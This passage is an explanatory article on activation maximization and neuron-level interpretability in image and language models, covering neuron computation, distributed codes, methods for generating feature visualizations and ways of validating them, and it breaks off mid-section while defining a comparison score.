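# Activation maximization and the attribution of model decisions to individual neurons

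## Neurons, directions and two questions about a unit

Activation maximization is a technique for studying a trained neural network by searching for the input that makes one unit, such as a hidden neuron or an output score, respond most strongly. The search produces a picture for an image network and a stretch of text for a language model. Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, trace the idea to Dumitru Erhan, who applied it in 2009 to a network trained on handwritten digits. Neurons in the early layers responded most to lines and curves in particular positions, while neurons in the late layers responded most to entire digits.

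A picture of what excites neuron N cannot establish that the model did X because of N, though this may be true in a given case. For example, knowing that a neuron responds to snow is not enough to conclude that the network labeled a photograph "ski resort" because of that neuron. The reason has to do with what a neuron is and where its activation goes.

### What a neuron computes

A neural network turns its input into an output through a series of layers, each a list of numbers computed from the one before. A neuron is one entry in such a list, and its activation is the value of that entry for a given input. In an example from Feucht and Bau, the previous layer has the activations 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and a neuron in the next layer has the weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01. Multiplying each weight by the matching activation and adding the results gives 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666. The network then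 applies a nonlinearity, here ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so the neuron's activation is 0.666. Another neuron in the same layer has the weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92. Its sum is about −3.02, so its activation is zero. After training, the weights stay fixed and only the activations change from one input to the next.

The word "neuron" is ambiguous in convolutional image networks. Such a network slides each filter, a small set of weights, across the image and records an activation at every position, producing one map of activations per filter. Feucht and Bau note that some researchers call the whole map a neuron, while others call it a channel and keep "neuron" for a single position within it. "Channel" is the unambiguous word for the map.

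Nearly all current language models are transformers, and their neurons have more structure. The model splits its text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and maintains for each token a vector, the residual stream, which is a running state that passes from layer to layer. Every layer adds to it twice. An attention block brings in information from other tokens, and an MLP block (for "multilayer perceptron") processes each token's vector separately. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the state after layer i as

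r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i)

where a(i) is the attention block's contribution and m(i) the MLP's. Since layers only ever add, a later layer can cancel an earlier contribution only by adding its negative. After the last layer the model converts the state into a score for every token that could come next.

The neurons are inside the MLP block. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, define a neuron as one computational unit in the block's intermediate layer, with a single number as its activation, taken after the nonlinearity. In the gated design that most recent models use, each neuron has three weight vectors. Two of them face the input: g, a row of the gate projection, and u, a row of the up projection. The third, w, is a column of the down projection and faces the output. Write x for the residual stream as the block receives it, after a rescaling step.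 Then

activation = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

contribution to the residual stream = activation × w

and m(i) is the sum of these contributions over all the neurons of the layer. The dot stands for multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU: it leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero.

Suppose that g · x is 3 and u · x is −2. SiLU(3) is about 2.86, so the activation is about −5.7, and the neuron adds −5.7 times w. If g · x were −4 instead, SiLU would return about −0.07, the activation would be about 0.14, and the neuron would add almost nothing. So the gate mostly determines whether the neuron has an effect, and the up projection determines the direction of that effect along w and contributes to its size. Because the activation can have either sign, researchers sometimes treat the two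 signs as separate "poles" of a neuron and ask what each one does (inneratom-ai, 2026, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*).

The neuron's output vector, w, is the same for every input; only the number that multiplies it varies. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, therefore describe a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector". A steering vector is one that researchers add to the residual stream to change a model's behavior. The open model Qwen3-8B has 36 layers with 12,288 MLP neurons each, 442,368 in all, and each neuron adds a single term to a very long sum.

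### What excites a unit and what the unit does

A neuron's gate and up projections determine when it responds, and its output vector determines what the response adds. These weights are separate, and the architecture doesn't require them to relate to the same subject. What makes a neuron respond and what its response adds are therefore two different questions, and an answer to one is at best a clue to the other.

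In neuroscience, a neuron's receptive field is the range of stimuli that can make it active, and its projective field is the set of connections it makes with neurons at later stages. The second term comes from Lehky and Sejnowski's *Network model of shape-from-shading* (1988). They trained a network to work out the curvature of surfaces from images of simple shaded shapes. Some of its units developed receptive fields surprisingly similar to those of real neurons in the visual cortex. Researchers commonly took those neurons for edge or bar detectors and had never associated them with shading. An experimenter who mapped only the receptive fields of the artificial units would have wrongly concluded that they were edge detectors too.

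Activation maximization is a way of mapping receptive fields. For a language-model neuron, we can also inspect the first part of the projective field, because w can be read from the weights. The rest depends on later blocks, which take the altered residual stream as input and may amplify the neuron's contribution or turn it into something else.

The two fields can look quite different. The leading example in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) is neuron 2,760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. This neuron adds the token "John" on a prompt about a password-cracking tool (John the Ripper) and on a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel. The two inputs have no evident connection, but the neuron has the same effect on the output in both cases. An automated description of the text that activates the neuron does not mention John. The sign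 also matters here, because the neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative. The neuron therefore adds −w, and a reader who looked up w and ignored the sign would get its effect backwards.

For another neuron in the same model, the trigger and the effect fit together better. Arora and colleagues gave the model 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and picked out neuron 8,079 of layer 23. Its automated description gives its trigger, in substance the word "is" in statements about state capitals. The researchers then rescaled the neuron's activation in steps from zero to twice the original value. This change alone moved the model's top answer from the capital (Austin) to the state (Texas) in most of the examples. That is evidence about the neuron's projective field, which a list of inputs that excite it could not have provided.

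The snow neuron, strictly a channel, is real, and its case is less clear-cut. In a scene classifier that Feucht and Bau describe, researchers ablated (set to zero) a single unit that responded to snow, and accuracy on the class "ski resort" fell by 9–10%. The unit clearly matters for identifying ski resorts, but the network could still identify many of them without it.

The effect of a neuron's output can also be studied separately from the inputs that activate it. The website *Neuron Persona Library* took the output vector of every MLP neuron in Qwen3-8B, added it to the residual stream in one run and subtracted it in another, and asked the model "Who are you?" each time. When the vector for neuron 271 of layer 7 was added, the model answered "I am a smallpox virus." In 34,220 of 884,736 replies, about 4%, the model described itself as someone or something other than an AI. But the vectors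 were scaled to between 0.5 and 1.25 times the typical length of the residual stream, far more than one neuron among thousands would ordinarily contribute. The experiment shows what an output vector can do at that scale, which may have little to do with what the neuron does when the model runs normally.

### Local and distributed codes

The discussion so far has assumed that it makes sense to ask about a single neuron, but whether it does depends on how the network represents concepts. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) distinguishes two schemes. In a local representation, each entity has its own computing element. In a distributed representation, each entity is a pattern of activity over many elements, and each element helps represent many entities. The table shows four concepts coded over four neurons under each scheme.

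| Concept | Local code (neurons 1, 2, 3, 4) | Distributed code (neurons 1, 2, 3, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| cat | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| car | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, −1, −1 |
| snow | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 1, −1, 1, −1 |
| bridge | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1, −1, −1, 1 |

In the local code, neuron 1 is active only when there is a cat. In the distributed code, neuron 1 has the same value for all four concepts, so it can't distinguish them on its own, and neuron 2 only separates cats and cars from snow and bridges. The concept can still be identified from the pattern of values across the neurons.

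Hinton and colleagues granted that local codes are easier to understand, because the structure of the network then mirrors the structure of the knowledge. They argued for distributed codes on the basis of what such codes do well, most clearly generalization. If chimpanzees and gorillas have similar patterns, learning that chimpanzees like onions changes weights that the gorilla pattern also uses, so without further training the network also predicts that gorillas like onions. The drawback is that each weight helps store many items, so no item is stored in a single place. A network can also combine the two schemes, with separate groups of neurons for very different kinds of thing and a distributed code inside each group.

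The activations of a layer can be treated as a point in a space with one axis for each neuron, and each row of the table as a direction in that space. The local code puts the concepts on the axes, while the distributed code puts them between the axes, so that each concept corresponds to a weighted combination of neurons. The dot product of the layer's activations with a concept's pattern measures how strongly that concept is present. For a cat in the distributed code, this gives 4 for "cat" and 0 for the other three concepts, which separates them as cleanly as the local code does. If patterns add when two concepts occur together, a cat in the snow gives the activations 2, 0, 2, 0, and the dot products are 4 for "cat", 4 for "snow" and 0 for the rest. Neuron 2 is at zero, although there is a cat in the picture and neuron 2 normally responds to cats.

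Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, tested whether patterns add in a real image network. They added the network's activations for a picture of an elephant to those for a picture of a pink ball, and the sum was close to its activations for a picture of both. Over ten examples, the effect was statistically significant in the network's activations and absent in the raw pixels. In a single illustration, subtracting "ball" from "pink ball" and adding "elephant" gave a result close to "pink elephant", as though there were a direction for pink. The evidence is limited, but it fits a good deal of older work on word vectors. Klindt and colleagues also report that in their earlier experiments on image networks, combinations of neurons were on average easier to interpret than individual neurons.

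### Why the neuron axes are special

Even if any direction can carry a concept, the neuron axes differ from other directions because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. For example, if two neurons have sums of 1 and −1 before ReLU, ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating the axes by 45 degrees first gives the same point the coordinates (1.41, 0). ReLU leaves these unchanged, so rotating back returns (1, −1). The result therefore depends on which axes ReLU is applied along. A purely linear operation would give the same result either way, and a network made only of linear operations would have no preferred axes.

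Researchers call a set of axes with this status a privileged basis. Arora and colleagues, following earlier work, define it as one where the architecture encourages features to line up with the axes. In a language model, the MLP activations have such a basis because SiLU and the multiplication by the up projection both act on each neuron separately. The MLP's output does not, because the down projection mixes the neurons together. Arora and colleagues looked for the smallest set of units that could account for how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between singular and plural verbs. They needed about 100 times fewer units when they counted MLP activations than when they counted entries of the MLP output, and they hypothesize that the privileged basis explains the difference. However, the architecture only encourages features to line up with the axes, so a network may still place many of them elsewhere.

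In a distributed code, neurons respond to mixtures. A polysemantic neuron responds to two or more apparently unrelated things. The best-known example is a neuron in the image network InceptionV1 that responded to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. A search for what excites neuron 2 in the distributed code would also turn up a mixture. According to Tigges and colleagues, early studies had found neurons closely aligned with recognizable concepts, and observations like the InceptionV1 one helped to turn the field away from neurons and toward learned sets of directions. The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (August 2026), Turner, Wu and Batson still took it as given that neurons are polysemantic and that each contributes to several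 features, depending on context.

Two months later Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argued that researchers had misread their own evidence, including the cat-and-car neuron, and that most neurons are intelligible. Part of the disagreement is about how to count concepts. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic, but point out that whether a neuron is called polysemantic can depend on what one treats as a single concept. For example, the "John" neuron has two meanings if one sorts its inputs by subject, but only one if one sorts them by the name that completes them.

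The choice of code also affects whether we can say "the model did X because of neuron N". Suppose a model answers with whichever concept in the table has the largest dot product, and it has just answered "cat". Under the local code, setting neuron 1 to zero removes all information about the cat, so it is fair to say that the model answered "cat" because of neuron 1. Under the distributed code, neuron 2 was also active and added to the score for "cat". But setting neuron 2 to zero only lowers that score from 4 to 3, and no other concept scores above 1, so the model still answers "cat".

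## Generating an image that excites a unit

Researchers usually begin studying a unit by finding out what makes it respond. One way is to run a collection of real images through the network and keep those that activate the unit most. In *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009), Erhan, Bengio and colleagues saw two drawbacks in this. It isn't clear how many images to keep or how to combine them, and often only part of an image causes the activation, but it is hard to tell which part by inspection. They proposed searching over all possible images instead, and named the method activation maximization.

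### The search

Write a(x) for the unit's activation on an image x, where x is a list of pixel values. The aim is to find

x* = argmax a(x), among images x of a given length ρ

Here "argmax" means the x that makes a(x) largest, and the length of an image is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values. Without a limit on length, the search could often raise the activation indefinitely just by increasing the contrast.

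For a unit in the first layer the answer follows directly. The unit computes a weighted sum of the pixels, so the best image is a scaled copy of its weights. Deeper units have no such formula, and Erhan and colleagues used gradient ascent:

1. Start from an image of random pixels.
2. Compute the gradient ∂a/∂x. For each pixel, it gives the rate at which the activation would change if that pixel alone changed.
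3. Replace x with x + ε ∂a/∂x, where ε is a small step size.
4. Rescale x to length ρ (they used the average length of the images in the dataset).
5. Repeat from step 2 until the activation stops rising.

Backpropagation computes the gradient, as in training, but here the input changes and the weights stay fixed. Erhan and colleagues took a(x) to be the sum before the nonlinearity is applied. This is a sensible choice because a nonlinearity can be flat over much of its range, and where it is flat the gradient is zero and gives no direction for changing the input.

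Gradient ascent can stop at a peak that isn't the highest, so Erhan and colleagues ran the search from nine random starting images for each unit. They were surprised that most of the nine led to roughly the same pattern, even for units in the third hidden layer. The pattern found for one unit also mostly did not excite the others. But these networks had learned from very small images, either handwritten digits of 28 × 28 pixels or patches of natural scenes of 12 × 12. On patches of 20 × 20 pixels, different starts no longer led to the same pattern, and the researchers suspected that the method had worked so well only because the data were simple.

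### Choosing what to maximize

The same search works for any number the network computes from the image by differentiable steps. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) distinguished the following targets for a convolutional image classifier.

| Target | Quantity to maximize | What the resulting image is about |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | One channel's activation at one position | A feature at a particular place |
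| Channel | One channel's activations over all positions | A feature wherever it occurs |
| Layer | The squares of all activations in a layer | Whatever the layer responds to strongly (the "DeepDream" images) |
| Class score | The score for a class before the softmax | Evidence for the class |
| Class probability | The probability of the class after the softmax | The class as against its rivals |

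"Feature Visualization" (Olah et al., 2017) uses the channel target for most of its images, which means exciting a whole channel rather than a neuron at one position. This target is useful for finding out what a feature is, since a channel applies the same filter at every position.

It is less obvious whether to maximize a class's score or its probability. The softmax turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total. If two classes have scores of 2 and 0, the first has a probability of 0.88. Raising its score to 4 increases that probability to 0.98, but so does lowering the other score to −2. An image can therefore increase a class's probability by containing less of the other classes rather than more of the class itself. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) maximizes the score for this reason. Olah and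 colleagues also got better images from scores, but they were not sure that this was the explanation, since it might also be harder to optimize through the softmax.

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, showed where such a difficulty could come from. If s(i) is the probability of class i and a(i) its score, then

∂s(i)/∂x = s(i) × [∂a(i)/∂x − Σ s(j) ∂a(j)/∂x]

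where the sum runs over all classes j. If the starting image gives the class a probability of one in a thousand, the factor s(i) makes the gradient a thousand times smaller. Taking the logarithm of the probability removes this factor and leaves only the bracket. Nguyen and colleagues preferred the log-probability, because an image that maximizes a raw score may suit a rival class just as well. An image for the antelope "hartebeest", for example, is likely to excite the unit for "impala" strongly too. Olah and colleagues had tried an equivalent of the log-probability and seen no improvement over plain probabilities, so the practical advantage is uncertain. In principle the two targets answer different questions: the score is about what counts toward a class, and the log-probability is about what separates it from its lookalikes.

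### Why plain ascent produces noise

On a modern image classifier, the procedure described so far usually fails. The activation rises steeply, but the image fills with fine, high-contrast noise. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, the network classified such an image as a bell pepper, although a person could see nothing like one in it.

Gradient ascent can produce an image dominated by a pattern that is rare in real images. Suppose a unit's activation is 3x₁ + 4x₂ + 12x₃, where x₁ and x₂ are the strengths of two ordinary patterns, such as a curve and a patch of color, and x₃ is the strength of a rare fine pattern. The input (x₁, x₂, x₃) may have a length of at most 1. The search starts at (0.6, 0.8, 0), which contains only the ordinary patterns and gives an activation of 5. The gradient is (3, 4, 12) everywhere. One step with ε = 0.1, followed by rescaling, leads to about (0.47, 0.62,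 0.62) and raises the activation to 11.4. The search ends at (3, 4, 12)/13, or about (0.23, 0.31, 0.92), where the activation is 13. The third input accounts for 11.1 of this, about 85%, and a person would see little in the image besides the fine pattern.

Now suppose we limit x₃ to at most 0.05. The best input is then about (0.60, 0.80, 0.05), and the image shows the curve and the patch of color. The unit's activation is only 5.59, of which x₁ and x₂ supply 4.99.

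The first image reflects a real property of the unit, its weight of 12 on the fine pattern, which the cap hides in the second image. But if x₃ never exceeds 0.05 in real images, the fine pattern never adds more than 0.6 to the activation, and the second image is the better guide to what the unit ordinarily responds to. Nobody knows the right cap for a real network, which has far more than three inputs.

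We can expect real networks to resemble this unit for at least two reasons. First, training on real images does little to correct a large weight on a pattern that real images hardly contain. Zhu and Cangelosi connect the noise with adversarial examples, which are images that a network misclassifies after a change too small for people to notice. Second, many network architectures move a filter across the image two pixels at a time. If the filter is three pixels wide, every second pixel lies under two positions of the filter, while the pixels in between lie under only one. The gradient adds up over positions, so it tends to be larger at alternating pixels, and the search imprints a checkerboard on the image. Olah and colleagues thought this was an important part of the explanation but did not claim to understand the noise fully.

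### Remedies and their side effects

Almost all later work on the method has been about keeping the noise out of the image. Every remedy restricts or redirects the search, so it can put something into the image that has nothing to do with the unit.

The simplest constraint is a penalty on fine detail. The search then maximizes a(x) − λR(x), where R(x) might be the total variation of the image (roughly, how much neighboring pixels differ) and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Blurring the image slightly at every step has a similar effect. But edges and fur are fine detail too, so a penalized image can make a unit that responds to a sharp texture look like one that responds to soft blobs. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in terms of probability. The image that maximizes a(x) − λR(x) is also the most probable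 image under a distribution proportional to exp(a(x) − λR(x)), so the penalty works as an assumption that images with a low R are common. The resulting image reflects both this assumption and what excites the unit.

Another remedy is to shift, scale or rotate the image at random before each step, so that it has to excite the unit under many small changes. A large shape survives a shift of one pixel, but a pattern of one-pixel stripes can become its own negative, so one step may remove what the previous step added. However, a unit that depends on exact position or alignment will look more tolerant than it is. The random changes can also greatly reduce activation. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, tested the techniques of Olah and colleagues on a vision transformer and found an average class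 score of 3.2 with the random changes and 12.4 without them.

Olah and colleagues combined such changes with a different way of describing the image. Any image is a sum of waves, each with a frequency, a magnitude (how strong the wave is) and a phase (where its crests lie). Instead of the pixels, their search adjusts a list z of wave coefficients, and the image is

x = F⁻¹(w · z)

where F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform, which adds up the waves, and w multiplies each coefficient by a factor that is larger for low frequencies. Equal steps in z therefore change broad shapes much more than fine detail. We can do the same to the three-input unit by writing x₃ as 0.05z₃. The gradient with respect to z₃ is 0.6 instead of 12, and a change in z₃ has only a twentieth of its size in x₃. The first step then points along (3, 4, 0.03) instead of (3, 4, 12).

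Colors need separate treatment because the red, green and blue values of a photograph tend to rise and fall together. Olah and colleagues measured these correlations in the training images and ran the search in color coordinates that vary independently. Their full procedure took 2,560 steps. At each step they padded the image, shifted it by up to 16 pixels, scaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels.

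The change of coordinates does not rule out any input. The best input for the three-input unit is still (3, 4, 12)/13, but the search takes longer to reach it. Olah and colleagues could not tell whether their method only speeds up the search or also leads it to different peaks. Either way, the image depends on when the search stops, and until then the search favors the broad shapes and typical color combinations of photographs. With deeper networks, fine detail still appears in the images. Fel and colleagues averaged the frequencies of images made in this way for all 1,000 classes of a vision transformer and found much more energy at high frequencies than in real photographs. They had not seen this with older networks.

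A more drastic remedy is to search only among images that a second network can generate. Nguyen and colleagues describe a generator G that turns a code h of 4,096 numbers into a realistic image. The search looks for the code that maximizes the unit's activation, a(G(h)), usually with a penalty on unusual codes. The images are far more natural, but it becomes unclear what they are evidence of. Images made with simpler methods for the class "bell pepper" contained scattered fragments of pepper, so it was unclear whether the network had learned the shape of a pepper or only its shiny green skin. A generator that has learned to produce whole objects will tend to produce a whole pepper whichever the network had learned.

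Nguyen and colleagues had some evidence that the classifier still influences the images a generator produces. They trained a classifier on photographs with swapped color channels, and the generator, trained on ordinary photographs, produced images in the swapped colors. The information about color therefore came from the classifier. It is harder to say whether this is also true of shape, because the generator contributes most to shape.

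Fel and colleagues wanted natural-looking images without a generator. Their method, MACO (for "magnitude constrained optimization"), starts from the observation that people recognize objects by the phases of the waves in an image much more than by their magnitudes. It fixes the magnitudes at their average r over a set of real photographs and searches only over the phases φ:

φ* = argmax a(F⁻¹(r e^(iφ)))

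MACO needs no penalty to keep high frequencies from dominating the image, because each frequency always has its natural share of the energy. The only random changes are crops and a little added noise. In a study with 174 participants, people judged which of two partly covered copies of a photograph would activate a class unit more. Those who had first seen MACO images generated for the unit did better than those who had seen images made with the techniques of Olah and colleagues. The latter group did not do detectably better than people who had seen no generated images.

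MACO's constraint forces every frequency to appear at its average strength, even if the unit responds to a plain surface or a single regular grating. In those cases, the image must also contain patterns that the unit does not respond to. Fel and colleagues partly address this by fading out regions that received little gradient during the search. They also point out that a network may rely on patterns outside the natural range, such as accidental regularities in its training data, and that an accurate image of these might have to look unnatural.

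### Methods in current use

Studies from 2025 and 2026 still commonly use the 2017 techniques, often with small changes. Zhu and Cangelosi applied Fourier coordinates and random jitter, scaling and rotation to three convolutional networks and a vision transformer. All four networks' images for "ladybug" had red and black spots, although the smallest convolutional network repeated the motif many times and the transformer's images were more diffuse. *Investigation of cardinality classification for bacterial colony counting using explainable artificial intelligence* (2026) uses Olah and colleagues' approach to examine a network that counts bacterial colonies.

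Many recent studies have changed what is maximized more than how the search is done. They maximize the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) does this in Fourier coordinates for microscope images of cells. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, use MACO on the few units that contribute most to a prediction, and check whether the resulting image preserves what the prediction depended on. With ordinary neurons, top-1 accuracy on the generated images was 0.92 for a convolutional network (ResNet-50) but only 0.11 for a vision transformer. With sparse autoencoder features, the transformer's accuracy rose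 to 0.99, while the convolutional network's fell to 0.83. The choice of unit can evidently matter more than the choice of regularizer, but which unit works better depends on the architecture.

MACO has also become a baseline for newer methods. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) found in *VITAL* that both MACO and the Fourier method produce repetitive patterns on several modern networks. Their method adjusts the generated image until its activations in selected layers have a similar distribution to those of real reference images, instead of maximizing activations. This discourages repetition because an image crowded with copies of one motif has too many high activations in some channels. ResNet-50 assigned the intended class to 29% of MACO's class images and to 99.9% of VITAL's. Participants in a 58-person study also found VITAL's images easier to interpret.

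However, reference images bring back some of the problems of datasets. Most photographs that excite a neuron for birds' beaks may also contain grass, and an image generated to match their distribution would then contain grass too. Görgün and colleagues therefore weight each activation by an estimate of how much it contributes to the neuron under study, which removes the grass only if the estimate is accurate.

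Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, have taken over much of the role of the older generators. Zhou and colleagues object to looking for a single best image, because the peak of a distribution in many dimensions can be quite unlike its typical members. They draw samples from

q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(βa(x))

where p(x) is the diffusion model's estimate of how probable an image is and β determines how much the activation counts. If β is zero, the samples are ordinary images, and as β grows they shift toward images that excite the unit. The researchers tested this on 100 features from DINOv3, a general-purpose vision model, with the activations at similar levels for each method. Four human raters judged how clear a meaning the images shared, on a scale from 1 to 4. The average was 2.92 for the new method, 1.92 for MACO and 1.95 for DiffExplainer, which adjusts the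 text prompt of a diffusion model. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their method may still favor natural-looking images over unnatural ones that matter to the network.

*LINE* (2026) doesn't use gradients. It alternates between proposing concepts in words and generating images of them, and needs only the neuron's activation on each image. Its images often activate the neuron less than DiffExplainer's, which the paper attributes to uninterpretable noise that gradients let into DiffExplainer's images. But a search through words can fail to find the feature a neuron represents. LINE starts from the names of ImageNet classes, and it missed a feature for graduation attire, which was unrelated to any of them.

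Researchers have also applied the method to diffusion models themselves. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) searches in the model's compressed space, because going through the decoder to the pixels would be about ten times slower and would add checkerboard patterns. Values in this space normally lie between −3 and 3, but the search can easily leave that range. The decoder then produces oversaturated images. Because this oversaturation comes from the decoder rather than the feature, the method needs extra penalties to prevent it.

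### Optimized images and dataset examples

Researchers optimize images despite these side effects, rather than just looking at real ones, mainly because things occur together in real images. If a unit responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch, researchers can't tell from the photograph alone whether the unit is responding to the bird or the branch, and more photographs of birds on branches won't help. An optimized image should include a branch only if the branch raises the activation or the regularizer favors it. Olah and colleagues describe this as separating the causes of a unit's behavior from what merely correlates with them.

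Nguyen and colleagues searched for images that would make a captioning model produce the sentence "A bird is sitting on a branch", and obtained branches with no birds. This suggested that a branch alone could lead the model to mention a bird, a hypothesis that nobody would have got from real photographs. They confirmed it by editing the bird out of a real photograph of a bird on a branch; the caption still mentioned a bird. They also generated videos for a network that recognizes activities. The frames had no sensible order, and the network gave similar answers when the researchers shuffled the frames of real videos.

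Optimization can also find inputs that a dataset does not contain, and it can target combinations of units. For example, it can search for an image that excites the unit for "impala" while keeping the activation of the unit for "hartebeest" low.

Dataset examples show what the network actually encounters, whereas an optimized image shows an extreme that it may never encounter. They also cover the whole range of activation, so we can see what excites a unit moderately or hardly at all. A standard search returns a single extreme, unless we optimize several images together and add a term that makes them differ. An optimized image can also be misleading on its own. For one unit studied by Olah and colleagues, it resembled the top of a dog's head, with eyes and downward curves, but the real images that activated the unit included a spoon with a color and texture like dog fur. The unit mostly responds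 to the fur texture, and the eyes were incidental.

A list of top examples has its own biases, though. Zhou and colleagues note that if the list includes every image above some threshold, many will be only just above it, and a small change in the threshold can replace much of the list. A list of only the few strongest images may contain just one unusual kind. Researchers therefore often look at both real and generated images, but they disagree about whether the generated ones add anything.

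### A check against the visual cortex

For most units in an artificial network, nobody knows in advance what image activation maximization should produce. But neuroscientists have established by other means what many regions of the human visual cortex respond to. Activation maximization can't run on a brain, since there is no way to compute the gradient. It can run on an encoding model, which predicts the brain's response to an image from the activations of an artificial network. If the generated images match what each region is known to respond to, that is evidence for both the encoding model and the method.

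Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, tried this on a recent encoding model, using Fourier coordinates. They avoided generators because a face in the image might then have come from the generator. Maximizing the predicted response of one region also tended to raise the responses of many others, so they subtracted the average response of the rest of the cortex. Across the early visual areas, V1 to V4, the images progressed as expected from small oriented edges to larger, more organized curves. The fusiform face area produced eyes, noses and mouths. The area MT, which responds to motion, produced streaks like those in a photograph of something moving fast, although the search could only produce still images. An area that responds to scenes produced straight parallel lines that did not look much like places.

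The same experiment shows how much an optimized image can differ from an ordinary one. The best image for the face area had a predicted response of 0.34, about four times the 0.08 for the one face photograph tested. Allowing color hardly raised the response but added fine texture on top of the face. The image that looked most like a face was not the one with the highest activation.

Bladon and Bent did not show their images to anyone in a scanner, so their results are about the encoding model. Shinkle and Lescroart (2025) tested their images on people in *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*. They used linear regression to predict brain responses from about 78,000 activations of an image classifier, added the regression weights to the network as an extra layer, and ran 2,500 steps of ascent through the combined network. For small volumes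 of tissue in the early visual area V2, the images had high-contrast patches in the part of the visual field to which those volumes were known to respond. They then generated images for five larger regions, showed them to two people, and measured the responses. In both people, four of the five regions responded more to their own images than to images made for the other regions. The difference was statistically significant for three regions in one person and for only the face area in the other.

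## Checking that the generated image explains ordinary behavior

A generated image can look meaningful but be a poor guide to how the unit responds to ordinary inputs. Most units can't be checked against established findings about the visual cortex, so researchers need to compare the image with what the network does on real data.

### Units that never respond to real images

The simplest check is to run many real images through the network and record the unit's activation on each. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) calls a unit silent if no training image activates it. A silent unit contributes nothing to how the network processes those images, but activation maximization could still produce a meaningful-looking image for it.

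A small change to the three-input unit described earlier shows how this can happen. Suppose that the unit subtracts 8 from its weighted sum and then applies ReLU:

activation = ReLU(3x₁ + 4x₂ + 12x₃ − 8)

As before, x₁ and x₂ are the strengths of a curve and a patch of color, x₃ is the strength of a fine pattern that never exceeds 0.05 in real images, and the input has a length of at most 1. For a real image the weighted sum is then at most 5.59, which is below the unit's threshold of 8, so the unit is inactive. An unrestricted search finds the fine pattern, where the sum is 13 and the activation is 5. A search with a regularizer that suppresses x₃ ends at about (0.60, 0.80, 0.05). A person would see a curve and a patch of color in this image, but the unit's activation on it is zero. The search returns it anyway because it maximizes the value before the nonlinearity (the weighted sum minus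 8), which can rise from −8 to −2.41 without activating the unit.

Silent units are an extreme case. More often, a unit responds to real images, but much less than to the generated one. Geirhos and colleagues observed a large gap between these responses in ResNet-50. The gap was smaller in a version of the network trained to resist adversarial examples, where a few real images even activated some units slightly more than the generated ones did. Readers can hardly judge a generated image without knowing this gap, which is easy to measure.

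### Comparing several runs

Different starting images can lead to different results, so researchers have to decide which result to show. Bladon and Bent found in 2026 that the image with the highest activation, the obvious choice, is not always the most recognizable. They ran the search five times for each brain region. For the face area, the image with the highest predicted response was not clearly the most face-like, and the clearest face they obtained did not have the highest predicted response in its group.

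They recommend choosing a representative image by looking at all the runs, rather than by activation. This is reasonable for an illustration, but it makes the chosen image weaker evidence. Researchers who pick the most face-like of several images can't cite its likeness to a face as a reason to think that the region responds to faces. Facial features appeared in every run, which is better evidence, but the published grid still involved some selection. Bladon and Bent state in the caption that they replaced one of its five images with the clearest face they had produced.

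It also helps to check what else the image excites. The image for the visual area V3 had a predicted response of 0.18 in V3 itself and 0.25 in V4, although the search had subtracted the average response of the rest of the cortex. The image therefore did not show what V3 in particular responds to. Selectivity also depends on the search settings. Starting the search for the face area at a low resolution and adding detail later raised the ratio of the target's response to the average response of the other regions from 3.6 to 13.3. All these results concern predicted responses of brain regions, and the researchers judged likeness by eye. The results establish that the problem exists, but not how common it is among the units of an image classifier.

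### Following the image through the network

Very different patterns of activity in earlier layers can produce the same activation in a late unit. If a generated image shows what makes the "cat" unit respond to photographs of cats, it should activate roughly the same earlier units as those photographs do, such as units for fur or paws. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on an unmodified Inception-V1, using the 2017 techniques of Olah and colleagues to generate images for units in the last layer, where each unit is meant to detect a known class.

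The test compares pairs of images one layer at a time. Its measure of similarity is the Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 if both images put the layer's activations in the same order from lowest to highest, and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The researchers calculated the average correlation for three kinds of pairs:

- r(same): two photographs of the same class
- r(different): two photographs of different classes
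- r(generated): a photograph and a generated image for its class

They then normalized the last of these by the other two:

score = [r(generated) − r(different)] / [r(same) − r(different)]

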